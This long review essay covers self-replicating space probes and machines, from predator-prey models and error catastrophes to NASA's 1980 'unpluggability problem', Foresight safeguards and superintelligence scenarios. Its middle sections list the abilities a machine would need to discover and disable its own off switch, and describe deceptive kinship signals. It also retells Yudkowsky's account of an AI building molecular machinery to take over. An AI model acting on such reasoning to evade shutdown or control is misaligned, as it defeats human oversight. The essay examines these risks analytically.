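Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated the predators directly. He linked 500 stars in a network, with probes travelling between neighbours, and applied the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. If *R* is the number of prey at a star and *P* the number of predators, then, leaving out travel between stars:

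- prey change at the rate *aR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *cRP*
- predators change at the rate *eRP* − *mP*

Here *a* is the prey's growth rate, *K* is the number of prey the star's resources can support, *c* is the rate at which predators destroy prey, *e* is the rate at which they turn prey into new predators, and *m* is the predators' death rate.

In most of Forgan's runs, each star could support 20,000 prey. Prey and predator numbers rose and fell over about nine million years, and they settled down when conditions were the same at every star. According to the second equation, the number of predators stays constant when *R* equals *m*/*e*. With Forgan's values, this means about 1,000 prey and 430 predators per star. The predators have removed 95 per cent of the probes the star could support, but a thousand are left, and Forgan concluded that predation would not explain why we see no probes.

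That conclusion depends on values Forgan chose for illustration. If predators were a thousand times better at turning prey into copies of themselves, the equations would give about one prey probe per star, so few that chance could wipe out the population. Forgan also put predators into the simulation at the start, so his results don't show how likely a mutation is to produce one.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, changed one of his assumptions. Foxes starve without rabbits, but a mutant probe that eats other probes could probably still mine. In their model, the predators therefore kept multiplying even after prey became scarce. Eventually they destroyed the original probes faster than those could reproduce, and the originals died out. The mutants then spread about as fast as the originals would have.

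Their model doesn't include the probes' locations, so it doesn't account for Wiley's point that predators can't catch the leading probes. But the result is plausible near home, where probes have stopped moving outwards. It is also worse for the makers than Forgan's result, because the galaxy would contain mutated descendants of their probes instead of obedient ones.

Chen and colleagues also advise makers, oddly, not to install a "kill" code that stops a probe from gathering material once it has mutated too far to recognise the originals as its own kind. They argue that linking recognition to gathering makes it more likely that one mutation will affect both. The result could be a predator that eats only the original probes, and the total number of probes would then no longer grow exponentially. But they are treating exponential growth as the purpose of the mission, even if the growth comes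 from mutants. Makers who worried about losing control might prefer mutants that can't gather material.

### Errors in the hardware

A probe can also deteriorate while its instructions stay perfect. Kowald (2015), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, bases this argument on his field, the biology of ageing. Cells make proteins with structures called ribosomes, which are partly made of protein. A faulty ribosome therefore makes faulty parts for the next ribosomes, which may work even less accurately. Mathematical models from the 1970s showed that if accuracy is below a threshold, errors build up until the cell can't make proteins at all, which is called an error catastrophe. Above the threshold, the error rate settles at a stable level, as it normally does in living cells.

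Kowald argues that worn or badly made tools would have the same effect in a probe's factory, "without a single bit being changed" in its computers. In what he calls a toy model, each generation works only 95 per cent as well as the one before and takes longer to build its successors. Reproduction stops when performance falls to 10 per cent of the original, which happens after 45 generations. With stars five light-years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light-years. The first 100 light-years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000.

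The 5 per cent loss is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. If each generation lost 0.1 per cent, the limit would be about 11,500 light-years. At 0.01 per cent it would be about 115,000, enough to cross the galaxy.

Kowald accepts that engineers could avoid the catastrophe, but thinks they would have no reason to. More accurate manufacturing needs more inspection and equipment, so each copy takes longer. Even without any deterioration, his probes would need 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light-years away, and he guesses that no intelligent creature lives longer than a few thousand years. The makers would want quick results from nearby stars and would accept probes that eventually failed. This is a reasonable account of how a space agency might behave, but as an explanation for the absence of probes it has the same weakness as Sagan and Newman's, since it fails if even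 one civilisation is patient enough to build accurate probes.

Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, disputes the claim that probes must fail after a certain number of generations. He considers growth rates, propulsion, the size of the initial industrial base and the motives of makers and machines, and concludes that probes may spread across the galaxy if initial conditions are favourable. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery cites him for the rule that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. If each probe attempts two copies, more than half of them have to succeed.

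The rule is correct, but it doesn't address Kowald's argument, because in his model each generation is worse at replicating than the last. Ellery replies that error-correcting codes would prevent the catastrophe, but Kowald's errors aren't in the code. Ellery's better reply is that factories can maintain their accuracy through precise measurement and calibration. Machinists have long made tools more accurate than the ones they started with. For instance, they can grind three metal plates against one another in turn until all three are flatter than any plate they had before. A probe that could do this with all its important tools would not have to pass on its parent's faults.

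Whether it could do so with every part is much less certain. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, points out that we have almost no experience of machines lasting more than about 50 years. Over longer periods, radiation damages materials, solder joints slowly change, and tin grows fine whiskers that can cause short circuits. The repair equipment ages too. Marinko was thinking of voyages of tens of thousands of years. REPRO's would be far shorter, but its factory would have to keep working for a thousand years. Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, argues more generally that probes, like species, would face one threat after another and that few lines would survive many of them. He bases this on a statistical pattern found in scientific publishing and golf tournaments, which is weak evidence about spacecraft.

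Deterioration would kill off a badly made line of probes before it could do much harm, but probes can copy themselves well enough to spread and still make enough mistakes to produce mutants. If each probe with the trillion-bit program makes two copies and any error is fatal, the population still grows as long as the error rate is below about 7 × 10⁻¹³ per bit. To expect less than one altered copy in the whole galaxy, the makers need a rate below 10⁻²³, more than ten billion times lower. Kowald's economic argument applies here too. Once the probes work well enough for the mission, makers who care only about the mission have no reason to pay for the extra accuracy.

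### Changes a probe makes on purpose

Accidental mutation therefore looks preventable if the makers are willing to build in much more accuracy than the mission requires. But these results don't cover a probe that can rewrite its own instructions. If it decided to change its design, it could write the new version into all five sets and calculate a new checksum, and the sets would match in every later comparison.

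An intelligent probe might have good reasons to change its design. If REPRO's factory were intelligent, for example, it would surely look for a substitute for molybdenum. The makers would probably approve of that change, and perhaps of the next hundred, but they would be too far away to review them. After thousands of generations, the probes might have little in common with the original design.

Wiley expects an intelligent probe to guard against mutation by recognising any offspring that is "severely and harmfully abnormal". But a probe that could examine its offspring this well could presumably examine itself too, which would make it more likely to disagree with its makers about what counts as abnormal.

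Ellery and Eiben would prevent their lunar machines from learning by fixing the connection strengths in the machines' control circuits, which are artificial neural networks, before building them. They admit this is difficult because manufactured circuits vary slightly and the connections need some adjustment to work properly. They also doubt that anyone could let a machine learn or evolve and still fully control the direction, and they consider partial control more dangerous than none because it gives an illusion of safety. Fixed circuits might be good enough for a mine on the Moon, but they would seriously handicap a probe that has to solve every problem without help in an unfamiliar planetary system.

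The makers could instead let the probe think freely but add a lock that blocks any instructions they haven't approved. But a self-copying probe builds all of its offspring's hardware, including the lock, so if it can change the plans it builds from, it can leave the lock out.

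## When did engineers ask whether such machines could be switched off?

In the summer of 1980, four people on a NASA study in California asked whether anyone could give a self-copying machine an off switch that it could not remove. Novelists had been raising the question for decades, and Tipler raised a version of it the same year, but the NASA team wanted such a machine built.

According to Freitas and Merkle, the study's leaders had informally decided to avoid the controversial topic of self-copying systems. Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, had already promoted such systems in a speech. In the third week of the ten-week study, he joined the discussions and insisted that someone examine the topic. Robert Freitas, the designer of REPRO, then formed a new team with Rodger Cliff, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982)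 published the findings two years later. The team had little time to think about consequences and described that part of its work as a blueprint for further study.

The plan was to land about 100 tons of machinery on the Moon as the seed of a factory. Its robots would mine the surface, refine the rock, make parts, and assemble them into useful goods or more factories, while people on Earth supervised and reprogrammed the system by radio. The team expected a factory to produce its own mass of similar machinery in about a year. A NASA workshop in 1979 had calculated that, starting from 100 tons of equipment, an ordinary factory would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, while one that copied itself would need less than 20.

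### Rules the machine could rewrite

The team wanted machines that would do what is good for people even when nobody had spelled out what that was. They gave the example of a literal-minded bulldozer driver who, when told to drive into the parking lot, does so even if the lot is full of cars.

Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics were an obvious starting point. They forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. A robot must also obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. The team thought the laws described the right behaviour but not how to produce it. A robot would need common sense, intelligence and consciousness to follow them, and nobody knew how to build those.

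The team feared that consciousness might arise by itself as computers became more complex, before the machines had any common sense. They recommended that researchers get the other qualities working first. They didn't explain what consciousness would add to the danger, which in the example of the man on the bulldozer comes from his lack of common sense.

They also argued that the laws might not last even if engineers could build them in. A machine that can survive and reproduce in a place nobody has prepared for it probably needs to reprogram itself, so it might write a program that gets around the laws. Engineers could put the laws into permanent circuits, but clever software can bypass a circuit, and a machine that repairs itself has the tools to rewire one.

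Engineers might try spreading the rules across so much of the machine that it couldn't understand the whole arrangement at once, or leaving them out of the description it copies from. The team expected neither to work. Laing had already designed, on paper, machines that copy themselves by examining their own bodies, a method von Neumann had distrusted. Such a machine would find any part that its description left out.

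The team concluded that it was "nearly impossible, as with people," to guarantee good behaviour in an intelligent, conscious machine of this kind. They added that people could teach machines right and wrong, and that machines would probably follow a moral code more faithfully than people do. They gave no reason for this, and it is hard to reconcile with their earlier argument about rewriting rules.

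### The unpluggability problem

The team wrote that many people take comfort in the thought that they can always pull the plug. It doubted that they could, partly because societies come to depend on their machines, and asked whether Americans could unplug all their computers, or even the Social Security Administration, which pays state pensions. The team also thought a machine might learn to protect its plug, much as people learn to defend themselves against other people.

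They called this the unpluggability problem. The name is a little misleading, since "unpluggable" here means that nobody can unplug the machine. They first asked whether it is logically possible to design an internal mechanism that lets an outsider interrupt the machine and that the machine can't bypass by reprogramming or rebuilding itself. They then asked what the "least sophisticated machine system" would be that could discover and defeat a disabling mechanism inside it.

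The new version is more useful to an engineer, because the answer tells you what to leave out. The team reached no firm conclusions, but thought such a machine would need at least four abilities:

- forming new concepts, which it would need in order to work out that it has an off switch
- inspecting itself, to find the switch
- writing its own programs, to get round a switch in the software
- rebuilding its own hardware, in case the switch is a physical part.

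A machine missing even one of these probably couldn't work out how to stop people from switching it off. The team left open whether all four together would be enough, and called this an urgent subject for research.

The list doesn't include self-copying. A machine that never reproduced could be impossible to switch off, while people could still switch off von Neumann's original machine, which follows its tape without understanding it. But a practical self-copying factory needs several of the listed abilities for its ordinary work, because it has to find its own faults and replace its own parts. It could most easily do without concept formation, as long as people on Earth were available to do the thinking, but an interstellar probe would have much more difficulty working without that ability.

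The list also covers only machines that defeat the switch deliberately. A probe whose radio receiver had failed would be just as hard to stop from a distance, and it wouldn't need any of the four items.

### Selection without a plan

In a section on the "sociobiology of machines", Freitas and Gilbreath give a reason why a machine that could remove its off switch would do so, even if it doesn't want anything. A machine's behaviour depends on its program, its copies inherit the program, and programs that lead to more copies become more common.

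The team's simplest case is a factory that concentrates on reproducing and neglects the work people built it for. Suppose ordinary factories split their time between making solar cells and copying themselves, and double in number every two years. One faulty factory makes only factories, so it and its descendants double in number every year. If there are 1,000 ordinary factories at the start, there are about a million of each kind after twenty years, and the faulty kind is growing faster.

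On the Moon, people would surely notice the missing solar cells long before that. The example also depends on the fault passing intact to every descendant and on nothing limiting the copying. If both kinds of factory had to stop after the same number of copies, the faulty ones would finish sooner but would not end up more numerous. Selection would then favour any factory that lost the limit.

False signals of kinship are a more elaborate case. A factory benefits from repairing and supplying machines of its own type and dismantling unfamiliar ones, which may be defective. But a machine that lets others inspect it closely risks revealing that it is unrelated to them, so the team expected machines to rely on some outward sign of kinship. An unrelated machine that happened to give the sign would receive repairs, materials and energy meant for kin, and could use what it saved to make more copies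 of itself. Machines that could detect false signs would then do better than those that couldn't. The team thought cooperation between unrelated machines might also evolve. They suggested that if machines ever became that sophisticated, people might no longer have the right to command them.

Deception of this kind would make the machines harder to switch off. The team also wanted its factories to reject corrupt commands, whether from other machines or from outside. A factory would therefore have to check that an order to stop was genuine, and if its test had changed, it would reject a genuine order as false.

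### Counting copies and cutting the power

To limit the population, the team proposed putting a generation counter in each factory's instructions, much like the one Ellery later designed in hardware. If each machine stops after making two copies and the counter allows ten generations, the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 1,024, or 2,047 machines. In Ellery's version, parents go on making two copies in every generation, so ten generations would give 59,049.

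Either limit works only if every copy keeps the counter. If a fault removes the counter from one new machine in 10,000, the chance that at least one of 2,046 copies will lack it is nearly one in five. Even if this happens in the last generation, that machine and its descendants will number 2,047 after ten more generations and will still be copying themselves.

The team's other main safeguard was a radio signal that would cut the power to one factory, a group or all of them. They expected this to be comparatively easy, because a factory distributes electricity from a central source, whereas every living cell produces its own energy. A signal takes a little over a second to reach the Moon, so people would know almost at once whether it had worked.

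If a probe ten light-years away malfunctions, the news takes ten years to reach its makers, and their order to switch it off takes at least another ten to arrive. By then the fault is at least twenty years old, and confirmation takes ten more years to come back. A twenty-year delay would hardly matter for REPRO, whose factory needs 500 years to build one probe. But a machine that doubled every year would have become about a million machines in those twenty years.

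Confirming a shutdown is also difficult. A probe can't send a message after cutting its own power, so it would have to report the shutdown beforehand. If the makers hear nothing, they won't know whether the probe obeyed, broke down or stopped reporting.

The team was more worried about self-copying machines much smaller than a factory, weighing between 100 kilograms and ten tonnes. A large population of these might become almost impossible to control. One proposed remedy was predator machines that would either attack a single type or take apart any foreign machine they met. The team claimed that a steady supply of predators could control an exponentially growing population if the predators destroyed machines much faster than the machines could copy themselves.

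This is true only if the predators start early enough. Suppose the prey double every year, and people release ten predators a year, each of which destroys 100 prey a year. If there are 1,900 prey at the start, none are left after seven years, but if there are 2,100, they outgrow the predators and number more than 20,000 by then. The team acknowledged that people would also have to keep control of the predators. They preferred to build a solution into the machines from the start, for instance by making them become infertile when crowded or, like Moore's lemmings, report to a central place for dismantling.

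One member of the team, von Tiesenhausen (1982), took the question of control further on his own in *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems*. He suggested that each factory dismantle its copying equipment once it no longer needed it and use the parts for production. This is more robust than a counter because a changed instruction can't immediately restore dismantled equipment. But he also wanted factories to be able to convert production equipment back if they needed to copy again, which reduces some of that advantage.

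He proposed that the first factory keep the supervisory programs and pass on only subordinate ones to its copies. He also allowed for an intelligent control system to handle unforeseen situations, but would have blocked its access to the automatic system that kept the factory running. His report ends with a list of unanswered questions, including where and how people would intervene. That is a large gap in a report on control, although he called it only a very first approach.

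Frosch left NASA when the presidency changed hands in 1981, and the new leadership chose not to fund the factory. Nobody tested these safeguards on a real self-copying factory.

### Grey goo

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, imagined replicators far smaller than anything the NASA team had considered. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) describes "assemblers", molecular machines that could build things, including more assemblers, from individual atoms and molecules. If an assembler in a bottle of chemicals copied itself every 1,000 seconds, and each copy did the same, there would be 68 billion after ten hours. They would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if the chemicals did not run out long before then.

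A machine that could feed on the natural world wouldn't have this limit. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread on the wind and turn all living things to dust within days. This scenario, in which tiny self-replicating machines consume the living world while copying themselves, is called grey goo. In a passage reproduced by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit founded in response to the book, Drexler explains that the replicators need not be grey or gooey. He used the name to mean that they could be superior in the evolutionary sense and still be less interesting than "a single species of crabgrass".

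Grey goo could be unstoppable without being "unpluggable" in the NASA team's sense. It needs no concepts or knowledge of its own design, because there are too many machines and each is too small to find. Drexler wrote, "We have trouble enough controlling viruses and fruit flies."

People would at least notice runaway copying on Earth. Ellery cites an estimate by Freitas that it would warm the planet by at least 4 °C within two years. But noticing would help only if someone could stop the machines.

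In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the danger to a much wider audience with an essay in *Wired* magazine, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He worried about robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines because, unlike bombs, they could multiply. He concluded that people should give up developing the most dangerous of these technologies. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004), the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama joined him in calling for a moratorium.

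Joy's proposal resembles Sagan and Newman's refusal to build probes, and it too works only if everyone complies. Neil Jacobstein, who led much of the later work on safety rules for the field, pointed out that governments can restrict nuclear weapons partly by controlling their materials, but molecular machines could use carbon, which is everywhere. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) also doubts that limiting research in open, democratic countries would slow it elsewhere.

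### Designs meant to be unable to evolve

The alternative was to let people build replicators but design them so that they couldn't spread out of control. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (June 2000) announced rules for this a few months after Joy's essay. The rules came from a workshop in February 1999, so they weren't originally a reply to him. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft them, set them out in full. The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves "in a natural, uncontrolled environment".

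One recommended safeguard is to encrypt the machine's instructions so that any copying error scrambles them. Von Neumann's machine could pass on a small change, but with encryption the offspring would get meaningless instructions and could not reproduce. Like error correction, this protects against accidents but not against a machine that has the key and changes its instructions on purpose.

Another is to make the machine depend on a "vitamin", a substance that doesn't exist in nature. People can then stop it by withholding the supply, and an escaped machine soon runs out. Ellery had considered something similar for his lunar machines, but thought that cutting off central supplies wouldn't work for an interstellar probe. The probe could carry a stock and divide it among its offspring. If each needed a milligram, 100 tonnes would be enough for at most 100 billion probes. Copying errors couldn't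 raise that limit unless some probe learned to make the vitamin.

The guidelines also suggest a "broadcast architecture", in which the machine stores no instructions of its own and receives them from a transmitter. Such a machine will stop if its receiver breaks, whereas one that must be ordered to stop, as in the NASA team's power cut, will carry on. Zuse's idea of keeping the instructions outside the machine had the same advantage.

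Stopping a probe ten light-years away would still take ten years, but the makers wouldn't have to rely on it recognising and obeying a special command. If the makers died out and their transmitter failed, the probes would stop too, so a berserker built this way could not long outlive its makers. But a probe able to record the instructions could play them back to itself, and the makers would have to run a powerful transmitter for as long as the mission lasted.

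The introduction to the Foresight Institute's rules says that accepting responsibility for the technology "is not optional", but the rules were voluntary. The drafters compared them to the precautions biologists adopted for recombinant DNA in the 1970s, which most laboratories followed. Those biologists were regulating experiments they could already do, whereas nobody could build a molecular replicator. Dyson thought the rules were "a bit too cautious", though he noted that people could relax them later.

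Freitas and Merkle went further in 2004, proposing a legal ban on any artificial self-replicating machine that was not "inherently safe". They meant that a machine must be designed so that it can't survive mutation or evolve, and must not compete with living things for resources or use them as raw material. They wanted national and international penalties for breaking the ban. If someone built a banned machine anyway, they expected defences modelled on those people already use against harmful organisms to work at least as well against it.

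They also argued that self-replication is nothing new, since people have always lived with plants, animals and microbes that reproduce, and already use engineered bacteria to make insulin. The comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, because organisms that reproduce can be hard to eradicate. Australia, for example, has been trying to get rid of its rabbits since the nineteenth century.

The NASA team's lunar factory would probably fail the test. It would not compete with living things, but the team expected its copies to differ from the originals as they adapted to new surroundings, and the main program to grow with each generation. An interstellar probe would have the same problem. Taken literally, the Foresight rule against copying in a natural environment would rule out both machines, because they are designed to copy themselves from local material. Freitas had worked on both designs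 before he helped write the guidelines, which were meant for molecular machines.

### Nobody needs the goo

In 2004 Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "gray goo", because the fears it aroused had hindered research on nanotechnology that involved no self-copying. In his Times Higher Education article, *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he called the scenario "an obsolete distraction". He still thought runaway replicators were physically possible, but he and Chris Phoenix argued that year that manufacturers would have no use for them.

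A factory could hold specialised molecular machines in fixed positions and pass parts between them, as on an assembly line. Jacobstein writes that a machine removed from the factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket". Such machines would also be simpler and more efficient than replicators that had to find their own food and carry their own instructions.

This is a good argument about factories on Earth. It is much less reassuring about a probe that arrives at another star with nothing to plug into, because the probe is worth building only if it can operate independently.

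It also doesn't cover people who want a runaway machine. Jacobstein thought that a determined group could, with considerable difficulty, build replicators as a weapon. He suggested deploying other machines in advance as an "immune system", a more elaborate version of the NASA team's predators. He admitted that a skilled attacker might turn the defences against themselves.

### Copying and self-improvement under one rule

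Some of the same people were already discussing software. The programme for the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), held a month before the guidelines came out, included a session on the risks of "Run-Away AI". The organisers asked participants to assume that human-level AI was likely within 5 to 30 years. Such an AI could redesign itself to become more intelligent and reprogram its own goals. The NASA team had also worried about machines rewriting their own rules, but those machines were factories that copied themselves.

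In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, brought AI researchers and others together at Asilomar in California. Principle 22 of the resulting Asilomar AI Principles requires "strict safety and control measures", which it doesn't specify, for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity".

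The NASA team had treated intelligence and self-replication as separate dangers, warning that intelligent machines might become adversaries even if they didn't reproduce, and that self-copying machines might become a threat even if they weren't intelligent. Principle 22 puts self-improvement and self-replication under one rule because either could lead to rapid growth. But it covers only systems "designed to" do these things, so it excludes any that acquire the ability without their designers intending it.

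## How did the probe enter writing on superintelligence and existential risk?

Sagan and Newman feared that a probe would copy itself incorrectly. Writers on superintelligence more often describe a probe that works as intended, which an AI builds and launches to serve its goals. This change took about 25 years, and much of it happened in work on why we have not found aliens and on the economics of colonising space. Writers in those fields took for granted that an advanced civilisation would have intelligent machines among its equipment.

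### Moravec's abandoned robots

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would eventually know enough to handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's*). He thought culture would then pass from one generation of machines to the next without needing people.

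Moravec combined reproduction and intelligence, the two dangers that the NASA team had kept separate, in one machine that also deliberately improved itself. He saw these machines as humanity's offspring, not as a disaster, and wanted people to help them develop.

Hans Moravec gave an example of how people might lose control in a 1995 *Wired* interview with Charles Platt, which Elon University excerpts in a collection of predictions. A company sends a small "seed colony" of robots into space to do research and report back to Earth. The company then goes out of business, leaving nobody to supervise them. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The robots turn all the local materials into machines, which becomes a serious problem for the pampered humans back on Earth.

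This story doesn't require a copying error. As in Dick's "Autofac", the machines carry on after the people who gave the orders are gone. Dick's survivors could trick the factories into fighting over tungsten, but superintelligent machines would be much harder to trick.

### Hanson's wildfire

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled a wave of colonisation in which the machines' original purpose is almost irrelevant. "Seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, grow there, and launch more seeds. Hanson assumed that the first to land keeps an oasis, because nobody can enforce ownership of an empty one when the claimants are travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumed that colonists have different values, or that their values can change.

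Selection favors colonies that put everything into launching seeds, because they reach the next oases before colonies that stop to build something lasting. Eventually everyone at the front travels at the highest average speed that still lets them replace their losses. If each oasis launches *N* seeds, and it takes *A* launches for one seed to survive, then *N*/*A* = 1 at the front. If the ratio were higher, some colonists could travel slightly faster, lose more seeds, and still replace their losses. They would pull ahead and become the new front.

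Colonists at the front also have a strong reason to build tough seeds. If a seed faces the same risk of destruction in every light-year, the number of launches needed for one survivor grows exponentially with distance. Doubling how far a seed can penetrate halves the exponent, which reduces the number of launches needed to its square root. By Hanson's figures, a trillion ordinary seeds are equivalent to a million that penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that penetrate four times as far.

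He compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists left behind would be in a hurry to catch up, so the region behind the front could be quiet and full of unused material, much like the space around us. But astronomers have found neither the "wall" of new colonisation that should also exist at some distance nor the old mines and launchers that might remain nearby.

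In Hanson's model, a colony's values might change because of a copying error or because its inhabitants changed their minds, and competition would favour the greedier version in either case. In April 1998, Hanson wrote in an online discussion of the paper that it was unclear how much mutation such colonists would undergo. In a message the previous month, he had explained that enforcing property rights could only slow the wave down, and that the resources needed to catch anyone who slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

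Hanson took up the Fermi paradox in *The Great Filter* (1998). He thought that self-reproducing machine intelligences weighing less than a kilogram might be able to travel between the stars within a few centuries. If even a few members of a civilisation wanted to send them, they could start an expansion that only another expansion would stop. Yet no such expansion seems to have reached us from any of the roughly 10²¹ stars in the visible universe. Hanson gave the name "Great Filter" to whatever prevents it.

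The filter could lie in the past, if life or intelligence almost never evolves, or in the future, if civilisations like ours almost always fail. Hanson thought most of it was probably in the past. He counted about nine hard biological steps, and added one for having the right planet and star and one for avoiding self-destruction. If the odds of passing each step averaged one in 100, the odds of passing all eleven would be one in 10²², low enough to explain why we see no other civilisations. He called these numbers a plausible fit, but nobody has measured the odds for any of the steps.

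He also raised a problem with Brin's deadly probes. A probe that destroys a civilisation might as well colonise the system too, since that would give it more probes and deny material to its rivals. A galaxy full of deadly probes should therefore look inhabited. People later made much the same point about AIs that destroy their makers.

### Two entries in Bostrom's catalogue

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought Hanson's colonists into the study of existential risk. In *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), he sorted existential disasters into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". He placed self-copying probes among the whimpers, in which humanity's potential or values slowly erode. Selection would favour "replicators that spend all their resources on sending out further colonization probes". Bostrom thought this colonization race might be impossible to stop once begun, so the only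 remedy might be to prevent it.

He cited Hanson for the race and Freitas's 1980 paper for the probes. Freitas's probe, REPRO, is an odd example of a machine that uses all its resources to expand, because its seed stops growing on a fixed date. But under Hanson's assumptions, a version whose seed kept growing after that date would have an advantage.

Bostrom gives superintelligence its own entry among the shrieks, in which a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and carries out the faulty goals its makers gave it by mistake. He doesn't describe it as using probes. In the appendix, he even presents superintelligence as a possible solution to the colonisation race. Colonists who spent resources on anything except growth would lose out, unless somebody could restrain the others everywhere. That might require what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level.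 He suggests that a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence could fill the role.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that each year's delay in settling the accessible universe prevents an enormous number of lives worth living. He still concluded that utilitarians should care more about safety than speed, because a short delay loses a tiny fraction of the future while an existential disaster loses all of it. On this view, a self-copying probe that used up the galaxies would be a disaster even if it never harmed anyone alive today.

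In *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?*, which appeared in the World Economic Forum's annual publication, Bostrom (2006) warned that an uncoordinated race could produce probes that consumed the cosmos "to no other purpose than to make more copies of themselves". The editors gave the passage the heading "Invasion of the robotic probes". Bostrom discussed computers more intelligent than people several paragraphs earlier, as a separate danger.

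Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full-time on the dangers of superintelligence, described how an AI might build molecular machinery in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). The AI works out how to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that manufacture to order, and gets somebody to mix the products. The mixed products form a crude molecular machine that takes instructions from outside, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker attached to the beaker. The AI uses this machine to build better ones, and those to build better ones still. Yudkowsky imagined this taking about a week, after which the AI could rearrange the matter of the solar system to suit its goals.

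Unlike grey goo, which spreads because nobody can stop it, Yudkowsky's machines spread because an AI directs them. They resemble the Foresight Institute's broadcast architecture, but that safeguard works only if people control the transmitter, and here the AI controls it. The AI also needs no spacecraft, because people lose control before anything leaves Earth.

### Six hours of sunlight

The most detailed account of a deliberate launch comes from two of Bostrom's Oxford colleagues, who were writing about the Fermi paradox. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, asked how hard it would be for a civilisation to send self-copying probes to every galaxy it could reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to imitate anything nature does, including reproduction and intelligence, and to automate any task they can perform. The plan goes like this:

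1. Robots build a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet and throw the material into orbit around the Sun.
2. Factories turn half of the material into solar collectors, which beam power back to Mercury and speed up the mining. Processing each batch takes five years, but the growth is exponential, and Mercury is gone after 31 years. Most of it disappears in the last four.
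3. The collectors form a Dyson swarm, a cloud of satellites that captures most of a star's light. About a third of the Sun's output reaches the launchers, which could be long electromagnetic guns, and half of that goes into the probes' motion.
4. The launchers fire probes directly at every galaxy within reach. More distant galaxies are out of range because the expansion of the universe carries them away too fast.
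5. Each probe that arrives slows down, lands on an asteroid or planet, builds a new swarm and launches copies at the other stars in its galaxy.

The self-copying part of each probe, which Armstrong and Sandberg call the replicator, weighs 30 grams. The rest is mostly fuel for slowing down. If *m*₀ is the mass at launch, *m*₁ the mass that arrives, *v* the speed and *c* the speed of light, then

*m*₀/*m*₁ = exp[artanh(*v*/*c*)/*k*]

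where *k* measures how good the rocket is. For a fission rocket, *k* is about 0.04. At half the speed of light the ratio is then about a million, so 30 grams of replicator requires 31 tonnes of probe. At 80 per cent of light speed the ratio is about a trillion, and the same replicator would need 32 million tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore matched each kind of rocket to a speed it could manage.

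| Method of braking | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Number of probes | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 1.5 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
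| No rocket | 99% | 1 kilogram | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

Two of the slower probes go to each galaxy, and they can reach 116 million galaxies with fission rockets or 762 million with fusion rockets. At 99 per cent of light speed, probes can reach 4.1 billion galaxies, but a collision with a speck of dust can destroy a probe, so forty go to each galaxy. Probes without rockets rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, which works only for the most distant targets.

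The six hours in the title are for fusion, the most demanding case. Together, the fusion probes would carry about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules of kinetic energy, roughly what humanity would use in two billion years at today's rate. For a civilisation with a Dyson swarm, this is a small amount of energy. The probes' combined mass would be less than a ten-billionth of Mercury's.

A 30-gram replicator is a very optimistic assumption. Freitas's seed weighed 443 tonnes, about 15 million times as much. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a one-gram acorn can build a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. But an acorn grows in soil, air and water that supply the materials it needs, with help from many microbes, and an asteroid provides much less. Armstrong and Sandberg also give results for a 500-tonne replicator, their upper limit, based on Freitas's design. The launches then take hundreds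 or thousands of years, which is still a short time on a galactic timescale.

Armstrong and Sandberg thought their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency were the weakest parts of the plan. The number of probes needed for one to arrive grows exponentially with the density of dust. At 99 per cent of light speed, reaching one of the farthest galaxies takes about 31 probes. With ten times as much dangerous dust, it would take about 700 trillion.

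### A launch too short to reconsider

In Tipler's and Freitas's plans, probes travel from star to star for millions of years and thousands of generations. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes go straight to their destinations, because a longer flight takes almost no extra energy once a probe is up to speed. Two or three generations are enough to reach nearly every star.

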